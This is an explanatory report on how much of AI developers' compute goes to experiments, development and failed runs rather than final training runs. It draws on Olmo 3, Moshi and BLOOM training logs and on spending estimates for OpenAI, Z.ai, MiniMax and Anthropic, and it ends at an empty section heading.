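# How much exploratory and failed training precedes a frontier model release

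## How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them to predict text, then turn them into assistants and software agents. By the time a developer releases one, such as GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, it has trained many other models. Some were tiny models used to test a single idea, some failed, and some were earlier versions of the released model.

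How much of this work is there compared with the training that produced the released model? And does it let anyone see dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, before the model reaches the public?

The amount of exploratory and failed training matters because discussions of cost and legal thresholds often consider only the last training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that if most of the spending goes toward finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks from dangerous capabilities now emerge earlier, during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model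 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then still unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, with little view of what happens inside the company.

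### From idea to release

No leading company publishes its whole process. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes all of its own, so its Olmo 3 models can illustrate the stages, although at 7 and 32 billion parameters they are well below the frontier.

Work begins with an idea, such as a different mixture of web pages, academic papers and computer code to train on. Developers can test such ideas on small models, which take little compute to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm of models, each trained on a different mixture. Each had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model. The team then fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance.

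A safety researcher could test the models in such a swarm but would find little, because models this small score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The Olmo team therefore measured how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte of the answer's text. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the bits-per-byte figure improves, but the model still almost never produces the answer, so its exam score stays the same.

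Developers then test promising ideas with ablations, which change one ingredient of a training recipe and keep the rest the same to measure what that ingredient contributes. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), for example, trained 26 models to see how minor architecture choices affect a model's later extension to long texts. It also released snapshots (or checkpoints), which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Anyone can run and test a snapshot as if it were a finished model.

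The developer also trains a series of increasingly large models and fits a scaling law to the results. This formula predicts loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, from model size, data and computing. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less computing, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023). Such forecasts are mainly of loss, and Kaddour and colleagues caution that loss does not always track performance on actual tasks.

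Before committing thousands of processors for weeks to a large training run, developers do derisking runs, which are smaller or shorter versions meant to find problems with less compute. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, though more for safety than for engineering reasons. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research (2026). Derisking runs produce the first models that resemble the planned one in design, but how close they come in ability depends on the skill. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion model. Before post-training, the 7-billion model averaged 54.7 on the team's mathematics tests and 30.7 on code, compared with 61.9 and 39.7 for the 32-billion model.

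The large run begins with pretraining, its longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model read about 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Staff watch the loss as it falls. Sometimes it spikes, which may pass or may ruin the run. Staff also stop training on purpose. OpenAI's research chief told Big Technology that running the company's foundation models often involves stopping at certain points, analysing what is going on and restarting. Each stop is a chance to test a snapshot of the real model, if someone has prepared suitable tests. A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a tester has to supply worked examples, tools or some extra training to learn what it can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for everything a tester does to bring out the most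 a model can do.

Mid-training continues on a much smaller body of selected text. For Olmo 3 that meant 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, followed by a short stage that taught the model to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which already has much of the released version's knowledge but can look far weaker. The 32-billion Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model that Ai2 built on it, scored 96.2. Their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, were closer, at 77.6 and 88.6. The test set-ups differed, and the Think model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so these gaps reflect both new skills and better use of existing ones. A base model's low score on a test for dangerous abilities may therefore only mean that nobody has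 yet drawn the ability out.

Post-training covers the later stages that shape skills and behaviour. In Olmo 3, the model first imitated good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization). Last came reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to its scores. Models late in this stage are the closest to the released version and often differ from it only by some further training, but that training can still matter. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days and got a better model, which it released as Olmo 3.1. Test results from an RL snapshot therefore soon go out of date if the run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured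 safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

The process is less linear than this outline suggests, because each stage has its own round of experiments, and many of those experiments can start only once a base model exists. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts one major development cycle in a process that consists only of pretraining and at least six in that of Olmo 3. So a good deal of the exploratory work happens while the final model is being made. This is fairly new. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues could still write that the vast majority of training costs went to pretraining.

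Next, the developer's own staff start using the model. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats it as a separate phase between research and external deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that this phase lasts weeks or months, and that internal versions of a model may have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public version. Staff can therefore test a model at least roughly as capable as the product. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers appear to have used internally first. Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from companies' reviews of models in this phase.

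Release is the last step, though the released model may not be the laboratory's best. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected laboratories to train a large base model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it (distillation).

### Units of measurement

To compare all these runs, one needs a common measure. The basic one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. Bills come in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of processor that does the training, and one GPU working for one hour makes one GPU-hour, so 8 of them running for 10 hours make 80. Utilization (MFU) connects the two units: it is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a training job really achieves. The conversion is

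GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the low end of its estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4o at 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common training GPU, peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The Olmo team reached about 41 percent utilization when it trained its larger model. At 40 percent, one H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $14 million. Halving the utilization would double both the time and the cost.

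That last step affects every comparison between experiments and final runs. Denain and Wu note that experiments use processors less efficiently because of waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. If a company performs as many FLOP in experiments as in its final run, but at 20 percent utilization instead of 40, the experiments account for half of the total FLOP but two thirds of the total cost.

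### What "everything but the final run" contains

R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to create models, not to serve customers. Part of it goes to the final training run, which is the training, before and after fine-tuning, that produced the released version. The development share is the fraction of R&D compute used for everything else. It combines four different activities.

Exploration is the open-ended search for new architectures, training methods and kinds of data. In preparation, the developer tunes and tests a recipe it has more or less chosen, using scaling-law fits and derisking runs. This distinction follows *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* by López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), who had access to the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. They call exploration "research" and preparation "development". Models from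 preparation are more useful to safety researchers because they resemble the upcoming model.

Failed and abandoned runs are waste in the ordinary sense. A failed run ends in an unusable model because of a bug, a bad setting or a bad design. An abandoned run is a large effort that the developer stopped, or whose model never came out under its intended name. The line between these runs and exploration depends on how a team classifies its work. López-Rauhut and colleagues count a run as failed if its model performed too badly to help choose settings, but they count a workable direction as design even though Kyutai later dropped it. Another team could classify the same runs differently and report a different failure rate.

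The remainder are finished models that the developer never releases. They differ from the other three because they work, and one of them may be the company's most capable model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes separating "unreleased models" from "internally deployed models", which it defines as models, public or not, that do privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research. It does so because unreleased models pose a distinct problem: their capabilities, and therefore the harm a thief could cause with them, may be especially hard to assess.

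Studies differ on whether they count the computing used to generate synthetic data. Developers now use existing models to write training text for new ones, which can take a lot of computing but doesn't itself train a model. Denain and Wu include it in their figures for R&D spending. Morrison and colleagues report it separately and leave it out of their development share; Ai2 generated the data on a different type of chip, whose hours are not directly comparable with those of the training cluster. López-Rauhut and colleagues leave out data collection and processing but count the training of a model that Kyutai built to generate synthetic speech. Two development shares may therefore differ widely even if the developers worked in the same way.

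### Who produces the evidence

The public evidence comes from people with something at stake in it.

- Spending figures come from stock-market prospectuses, investor documents and press reports, which analysts such as Epoch AI turn into estimates. Companies write the originals to raise money. Epoch AI warns that the documents behind its OpenAI figures, which journalists saw in 2024, rest partly on projections and are not completely reliable.
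- Complete training records exist only for open projects like Olmo and Moshi. These laboratories make a point of openness and have little reason to hide failures. The researchers who analyse the records want fuller environmental reporting, and a large hidden cost helps their case.
- Developers write technical reports about their own models and gain from looking efficient. Ettinger and colleagues complain of the habit of giving the cost of a model as one dollar figure, such as the $5.576 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.
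- Scaling experiments come from company and university researchers, who can more easily publish a formula that predicts well than one that fails.
- Developers run most tests of unfinished models themselves, and they want to release the model. Outside testers depend on them for access.
- Incident reports usually come from the company where the incident happened, which largely decides what to disclose.
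- Laws and company safety frameworks set out what someone must test, or has promised to. Whether the test took place, and on which version of the model, is a separate matter.

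## What company spending shows

Spending is the best public evidence of how the largest AI developers divide their computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers, much smaller than OpenAI, that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. By these estimates, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute money on something other than training the models they released.

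The last two columns of this table follow from Denain and Wu's estimates by arithmetic.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |

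Analysts used to assume lower ratios. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing of its final run, so the final run would make up between 25% and about 83% of the total. All three companies in the table are above that 1.2 to 4 range, MiniMax only slightly. The comparison is loose because a company's R&D spending also covers basic research that isn't tied to any single model.

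Press coverage has often left out the development share. In the best-known case, many articles said DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost less than $6 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. It states in the same passage that this covers only the model's official training and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. The full bill would be about $25 million if DeepSeek's spending was split like MiniMax's, or about $45 million if it was split like Z.ai's. These figures only illustrate scale, since DeepSeek has not published its R&D spending.

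### Where the spending figures come from

The OpenAI figure is based on reports by The Information and The New York Times, whose journalists saw documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's summary of these reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and therefore $2 billion of research compute, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and the share of the final runs would fall to 8 percent.

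Epoch AI added OpenAI's "training" and "research" spending together because outsiders don't know how the company separates the two. Reading the $3 billion as the cost of final runs would be a mistake.

Epoch AI roughly checked the total against OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and was widely reported to be substantially unprofitable, so its costs must have been well above $4 billion. Compute spending of about $6 billion would fit that. The check supports the total but doesn't show how OpenAI divided it.

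Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself, and most of that cost comes from one model, GPT-4.5. It had better evidence about the computers used for GPT-4.5 than about the number of operations. Using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors. It also assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. In the highest case, GPT-4.5 alone would account for 24 percent of the R&D bill.

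Epoch AI estimated the training FLOP for OpenAI's other models and converted them into dollars. Some of these estimates are very rough. The range for Sora Turbo, a video generator, runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For the "o-series" reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took 1 to 30 percent as much computing as training their base models. All these models matter less to the total than GPT-4.5 because even GPT-4o probably cost a small fraction as much.

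The R&D totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents the companies had to publish before selling shares, which are better sources than press accounts of projections. Z.ai's figure is incomplete, though, because it covers only fees to outside computing services, and the company also owns and leases some equipment. Its true total is therefore somewhat higher than $216 million, and the share spent on final runs is somewhat lower than 12.3 percent. MiniMax rents all its computing, so its total doesn't have this gap.

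In a separate breakdown based on MiniMax's documents, Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Spending over the longer period cannot be lower, so either the two figures cover different accounting lines or one of them is wrong. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the twelve months, and final runs made up less than 22.6 percent of the total.

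All three estimates also depend on the assumed lag between spending and release. Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compare each spending period with the models released in a window that begins one quarter later. For example, they compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025. The length of the lag matters when spending grows fast, as OpenAI's does. Its compute spending grows about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is about 32 percent a quarter. If the real lag were two quarters, the right spending period for OpenAI would start a quarter earlier, and its total would be about 24 percent smaller. The final runs would then account for 12.6 percent of the total instead of 9.6 percent.

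Finally, the estimates depend on which models count. When a company released a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base model's training once. They leave out models that a company sold to particular customers without releasing them publicly. They think the omission changes little, because such models were probably public models with a small amount of extra training.

### Turning operations into dollars

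MiniMax and Z.ai published most of their models, which lets outsiders estimate the FLOP behind them. To compare those FLOP with the companies' spending, Denain and Wu convert them into GPU-hours and multiply by a rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume that the companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

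A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.12 million GPU-hours on H800s, since each GPU performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per hour at 25 percent utilization. At $2.25 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.5 million.

Utilization and price are not known precisely. Denain and Wu use utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and prices of $1.50 to $3. For the same run, 35 percent utilization at $1.50 gives a cost of $1.2 million, and 15 percent at $3 gives $5.6 million. Utilization and price are unlikely to both be at these extremes, so Denain and Wu run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values 50,000 times to show the spread of results. The ends of each input range are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values drawn. If utilization and price vary independently, about four fifths of the draws for this run would fall between $1.5 million and $4.5 million.

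In each draw, Denain and Wu apply the same utilization and the same price to all the models. This is sensible because a company that got cheap processors for one model probably got them for the next one too. If Denain and Wu drew new values for every model, overestimates for some would cancel underestimates for others, and the total would look more certain than it is.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs its own utilization figure because the model has to write out many attempts at each task, and writing text keeps a processor less busy than training does. Denain and Wu put RL utilization at 5 to 20 percent in the main text of their article but at 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At $2.25 per hour, 10^24 FLOP of RL would cost $3.2 to $12.6 million with the first range and $6.3 to $63 million with the second. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail, so they probably used its range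 for their results.

How much this matters depends on how much RL a model went through. If a tenth of a model's FLOP went into RL, using the middle of the appendix's range instead of the middle of the text's range would make the estimated cost of the whole model about 1.4 times as high. That could change Z.ai's 12.3 percent by several points, but the final runs would still account for well under half of the spending.

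The largest source of error in the MiniMax estimate is one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little about its training for a precise cost estimate, so Denain and Wu give a median of $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. They find the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. When they remove the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of the R&D total drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. They call this a lower bound because it excludes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the R&D total.

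If Hailuo 02 is added back at $5 million, the low end of its interval, MiniMax's final runs take about 16 percent of its R&D compute spending. At $51 million, the high end, they take about 48 percent. If the other models also cost more than the middle estimate, the final runs could have taken more than half. So the claim that final runs are a minority of spending is quite secure for OpenAI and Z.ai, but only probable for MiniMax.

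### Spending compared with computing

Because experiments use processors less efficiently than final runs do, their share of spending is larger than their share of FLOP. Denain and Wu do not convert their results into FLOP, but a conversion is possible if one assumes how much more efficient the final runs were. Let *s* be the final runs' share of spending, and let *r* be their utilization divided by that of everything else. If all GPU-hours cost the same, then

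final runs' share of FLOP = *sr* ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

If final runs yielded twice as many FLOP per dollar as other work (*r* = 2), they would account for 17.5 percent of OpenAI's FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of its spending. Their share of FLOP would be 22 percent at Z.ai and 37 percent at MiniMax. Total development compute would then be 5.7 times that of the final runs at OpenAI, 4.6 times at Z.ai and 2.7 times at MiniMax. These multiples are much closer to the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed, and MiniMax's falls within it. For final runs to make up half of all FLOP, *r* would have to be 3.4 at MiniMax and more than 9 at OpenAI.

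Nobody has published a measured ratio for these companies, and it probably differs between kinds of work. A long derisking run on thousands of processors may be nearly as efficient as the final run it prepares for. Thousands of short tests, with waiting and debugging in between, will be much less efficient. The efficiency of final runs may also be falling as developers add more RL to them. Spending is the right measure for questions about money, including how much a competitor could save by copying, but the figures in the table are too high as estimates of how much training took place outside the final runs, by an amount that outsiders can't determine.

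### What the rest of the money bought

The nine tenths in the OpenAI estimate is what remains after subtracting estimated spending on the final runs from the total. Along with any failed runs, it includes experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and idle processors, because a company pays for rented machines whether or not they are working. The estimate therefore doesn't show that nine tenths of the company's training failed.

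Much of this work was successful. An ablation that shows a new ingredient to be useless is a success because it keeps that ingredient out of the final run. A derisking run that crashes may prevent a much more expensive crash later. Some of the work done in late 2024 was for models that OpenAI released after March 2025, outside the window Epoch AI used. When a company's budget triples every year, preparation for the next models makes up a large part of current spending.

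The OpenAI figure gives only an upper limit on the cost of failed runs in 2024, about $4.5 billion. The actual cost may have been far lower.

The same figure also doesn't show how many models there were to test, because a high development share is compatible with a few large runs or many small ones. $4.5 billion would pay for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5 (at the mid-range estimate of $390 million each), about 1,800 runs of 10^24 FLOP (at $2.5 million each), or a vastly larger number of tiny ablations. Several unreleased models the size of GPT-4.5 would give safety researchers repeated opportunities to look for dangerous capabilities before a release, while a great many tiny models would give them almost none.

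### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu use the differences between the three shares to test an argument about how cheaply competitors can catch up. A company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to pay for experiments to find out which ones work at scale. A company further behind can skip some of these experiments by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on that model's output. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. If followers do save on experiments, a larger share of their R&D spending should go to final runs.

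MiniMax fits the prediction, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's. There is also evidence that it learned from a leader. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Moonshot. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. It was also well behind the frontier, but its share of 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent, and both estimates have wide margins of error. Denain and Wu mention weak evidence that Z.ai also learned from a leader. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but that could be because GLM-5 learned from the web, which contains a lot of text by Claude.

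Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and there are reasons to give it even less weight. MiniMax's high share depends on Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its lower bound is 12.2 percent, almost exactly Z.ai's figure, which removes most of the support for the prediction. The OpenAI figure also covers an earlier period than most of the two Chinese companies' spending, so differences between years could be mistaken for differences between leaders and followers.

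The final run's share of spending may be the wrong thing to measure, because a follower that trains on a leader's output can save on both experiments and the final run. If both fall by half, the share stays the same even though the company has halved its spending. Z.ai's result would be compatible with large savings of this kind. OpenAI's R&D compute bill was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, but the followers' models were also less capable, so the gap in spending doesn't settle whether they saved this way.

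A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of ability. This would matter for safety because it would show how long a dangerous capability stays with the company that first develops it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides one data point on the time involved, though not on the cost. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best publicly downloadable model on an index of cyber capabilities, and that it matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

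### Newer filings

Denain and Wu hoped that the stock-market listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and observers now expect OpenAI to follow in 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026.

Before that, the best estimate for Anthropic came from Epoch AI, which put the company's R&D compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, or 42 percent of all its expenses, and the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion. Epoch AI called these estimates somewhat speculative because they relied on The Information's reporting of projections that Anthropic had labelled "optimistic". R&D took an even larger share of compute spending at the two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent almost four times as much on R&D compute as on serving customers in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about twenty times as much in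 the first half of that year.

The prospectus has firmer numbers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Spending also rose steeply within the half-year, with $5.6 billion of the total coming in the second quarter, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Most of the total went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That puts R&D compute at about $4.5 billion or more, so Anthropic appears to have spent more on it in six months than Epoch AI estimated for all of 2025.

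This happened while the company's revenue grew fourteenfold, from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. R&D still took the larger part of the computing, even with all those customers to serve.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 and $63 billion. High R&D spending looks better to investors than a high cost of serving each customer, because the company can present it as an investment in future products. The Securities and Exchange Commission had not checked how Anthropic divided its spending between the two, since the cover of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the agency had not passed upon the document's accuracy or adequacy.

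Denain and Wu's method also requires the cost of the final runs, in addition to an R&D total. Estimating that cost takes either the FLOP behind each Claude model or the size of the cluster and the length of the run. OpenAI's 9.6 percent from 2024 is not a sound substitute for Anthropic's share in 2026, since the share may have risen or fallen as budgets and training methods changed.

OpenAI's newer figures are even less detailed. Its audited accounts for 2025, made public by a journalist rather than in a filing, show costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. But those payments include much of the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure spending on R&D compute.

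Total spending keeps rising quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

The most recent R&D spending may also include more work that doesn't train any model. Researchers now use AI agents to write and run their code, which takes compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this use at OpenAI, valued at customer prices, had recently doubled about every month. If companies count it as R&D compute, their development share can grow even if they run no more experiments.

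## What complete records of training runs show

Spending figures for the largest companies don't distinguish useful experiments from crashed ones, but a few open developers have logged their training runs, and researchers have added up the logs. In the most detailed tally, which covers Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted 1,485,329 GPU-hours for the final training runs and 6,849,712 for development. Development took 82.2 percent of the total, so the whole project used 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

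This project is small by the standards of the leading companies. At $2 per GPU-hour, everything in the tally would cost about $17 million, roughly 1/300 of OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute in 2024.

### Olmo 3 by stage

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
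| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| RL, writing attempts | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |
| RL, updating the model | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |

A training stage can spend most of its compute on development and still account for little of the total. Preference tuning took more than 33 hours of experiments for every hour of final training, but it made up only 1 percent of all development. Pretraining spent the smallest share of its hours on development, yet accounted for 41 percent of all development hours. Experiments on mid-training and data mixtures used 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as all the final runs combined.

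The percentages depend heavily on how long the final run is at each stage. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, and a full practice run would have doubled that. The final preference tuning of the 32-billion reasoning model took 661 GPU-hours, so Ai2 could have tried a hundred versions of that step with about 6 percent of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

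Even a single RL run takes a lot of compute, but development still accounted for more than 91 percent of RL's GPU-hours. In Olmo 3's RL, one group of GPUs generated attempts at tasks, and another used the scored attempts to update the model. The second group spent about three quarters of its time waiting for the first, and the GPU-hours include that waiting. If the experiments involved as much waiting as the final runs, about 380,000 of the 503,000 GPU-hours for updating the model were spent idle.

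The 82.2 percent figure also depends on counting four released models as final: a reasoning and an instruction-following version at each of the two sizes. The largest reasoning model took about 1.22 million GPU-hours. Counting only that model as final would lower the final runs' share from 17.8 percent to 14.6 percent.

### Counting runs and counting compute

Moshi, the speech model from Kyutai, has 7 billion parameters and took nine months to develop. It has four modules: a text model called Helium that serves as its backbone, a component that turns sound into tokens and back, a component that generates synthetic speech for training, and the main model. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the logs of 3,534 training runs, along with overall figures for Helium. The project took 3.26 million GPU-hours in total.

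Final training accounted for less than 4 percent of the total. Designing the architecture and tuning its settings took 71 percent, ablations and safety analyses 11 percent, failed runs about 10 percent, and debugging 3.9 percent. Most of the ablations did not help prepare the final run. Kyutai did them after training the final model but before releasing it, to justify its choices in a paper.

Of the 3,534 logged runs, 1,472 (42 percent) failed, but these used only about a tenth of the compute because Kyutai cancelled most of them quickly. The average failed run therefore used about 220 GPU-hours, while the average for all other logged runs was about 1,200. Only four failed runs used more than a GPU-year (one GPU running for a year, or 8,760 GPU-hours), compared with 13 of the 80 ablation runs.

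Both figures are correct. Of the researchers' attempts, 42 percent failed, but those failures accounted for 10 percent of the cost, which is the figure to compare with company spending. Because the two figures differ by about a factor of four, a failure rate can mislead if it doesn't specify whether it measures attempts or cost.

The run counts exclude Helium because Kyutai supplied only its development and final totals, but the percentages of compute by activity appear to include it. Any failed runs in Helium's development are therefore missing from the 10 percent. Helium also raises final training's share of compute. It used 14 percent of all compute, and its final run took 15.5 percent of that, a much larger share than for the other modules. Without Helium, final training falls to about 2 percent of the total.

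Compute was also concentrated in a small number of runs. Leaving Helium out again, the roughly 460 runs of at least a GPU-month (about 730 GPU-hours) were 13 percent of all runs but used 89 percent of the compute. Nineteen runs, each longer than three GPU-years, used 30 percent of the compute. Another 42 percent of runs took less than a GPU-day each and together used almost none. These short runs are a different group from the failed runs.

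Some of those largest runs were as big as the final one. Pretraining the main model took 35 percent of the project's compute, and the final run took 3.9 percent of that pretraining compute, or about five GPU-years. Runs of more than five GPU-years used 43 percent of the pretraining compute, enough for about ten runs of that size. So Kyutai seems to have pretrained the main model at full scale about ten times, though some of these runs were probably ablations done afterwards.

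### Older tallies

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter language model that a workshop of more than a thousand researchers built on a French public supercomputer in 2021 and 2022. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the final run took 31 percent of the project's GPU-hours (1.08 million of 3.46 million) and 37 percent of its electricity. The shares differ because the final run used Nvidia's A100 processors, while much of the other work ran on the older V100. An A100's rated peak speed is about 2.5 times that of a V100, so the final run may have accounted for about half of the project's FLOP. These figures cover only work done on that supercomputer.

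*BLOOM* (2022) reports that Meta estimated the total carbon footprint of its project to develop OPT, a model of similar size, at roughly twice that of the final training run.

Ai2 published its first tally before Olmo 3, and later papers report its findings differently. Morrison and colleagues wrote in 2026 that development had taken about 50 percent of total compute in that work. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also attributes at least half of the total footprint to the additional training runs. But López-Rauhut and colleagues put final training at two thirds, which leaves one third for development.

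*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reported that development used 459 megawatt-hours and final training 913. Its abstract puts development at about 50 percent "of that of training", which makes development a third of the two combined and final training two thirds. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, misreports development as half of the total and so understates how much its share has grown. Measured by energy, that share rose from 33 percent to 81 percent.

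The development share would rise from 33 to 40 percent if it included six models that the original lists as final runs, but that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Measured in GPU-hours, the share appears to be 41 percent (680,000 of 1.65 million), but that total probably omits some final training. The remaining 970,000 hours are too few to use 913 megawatt-hours, even with every processor at full power. One of the final models was trained on a separate supercomputer, LUMI, which may explain the gap.

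### Partial records: SmolLM3 and Marin

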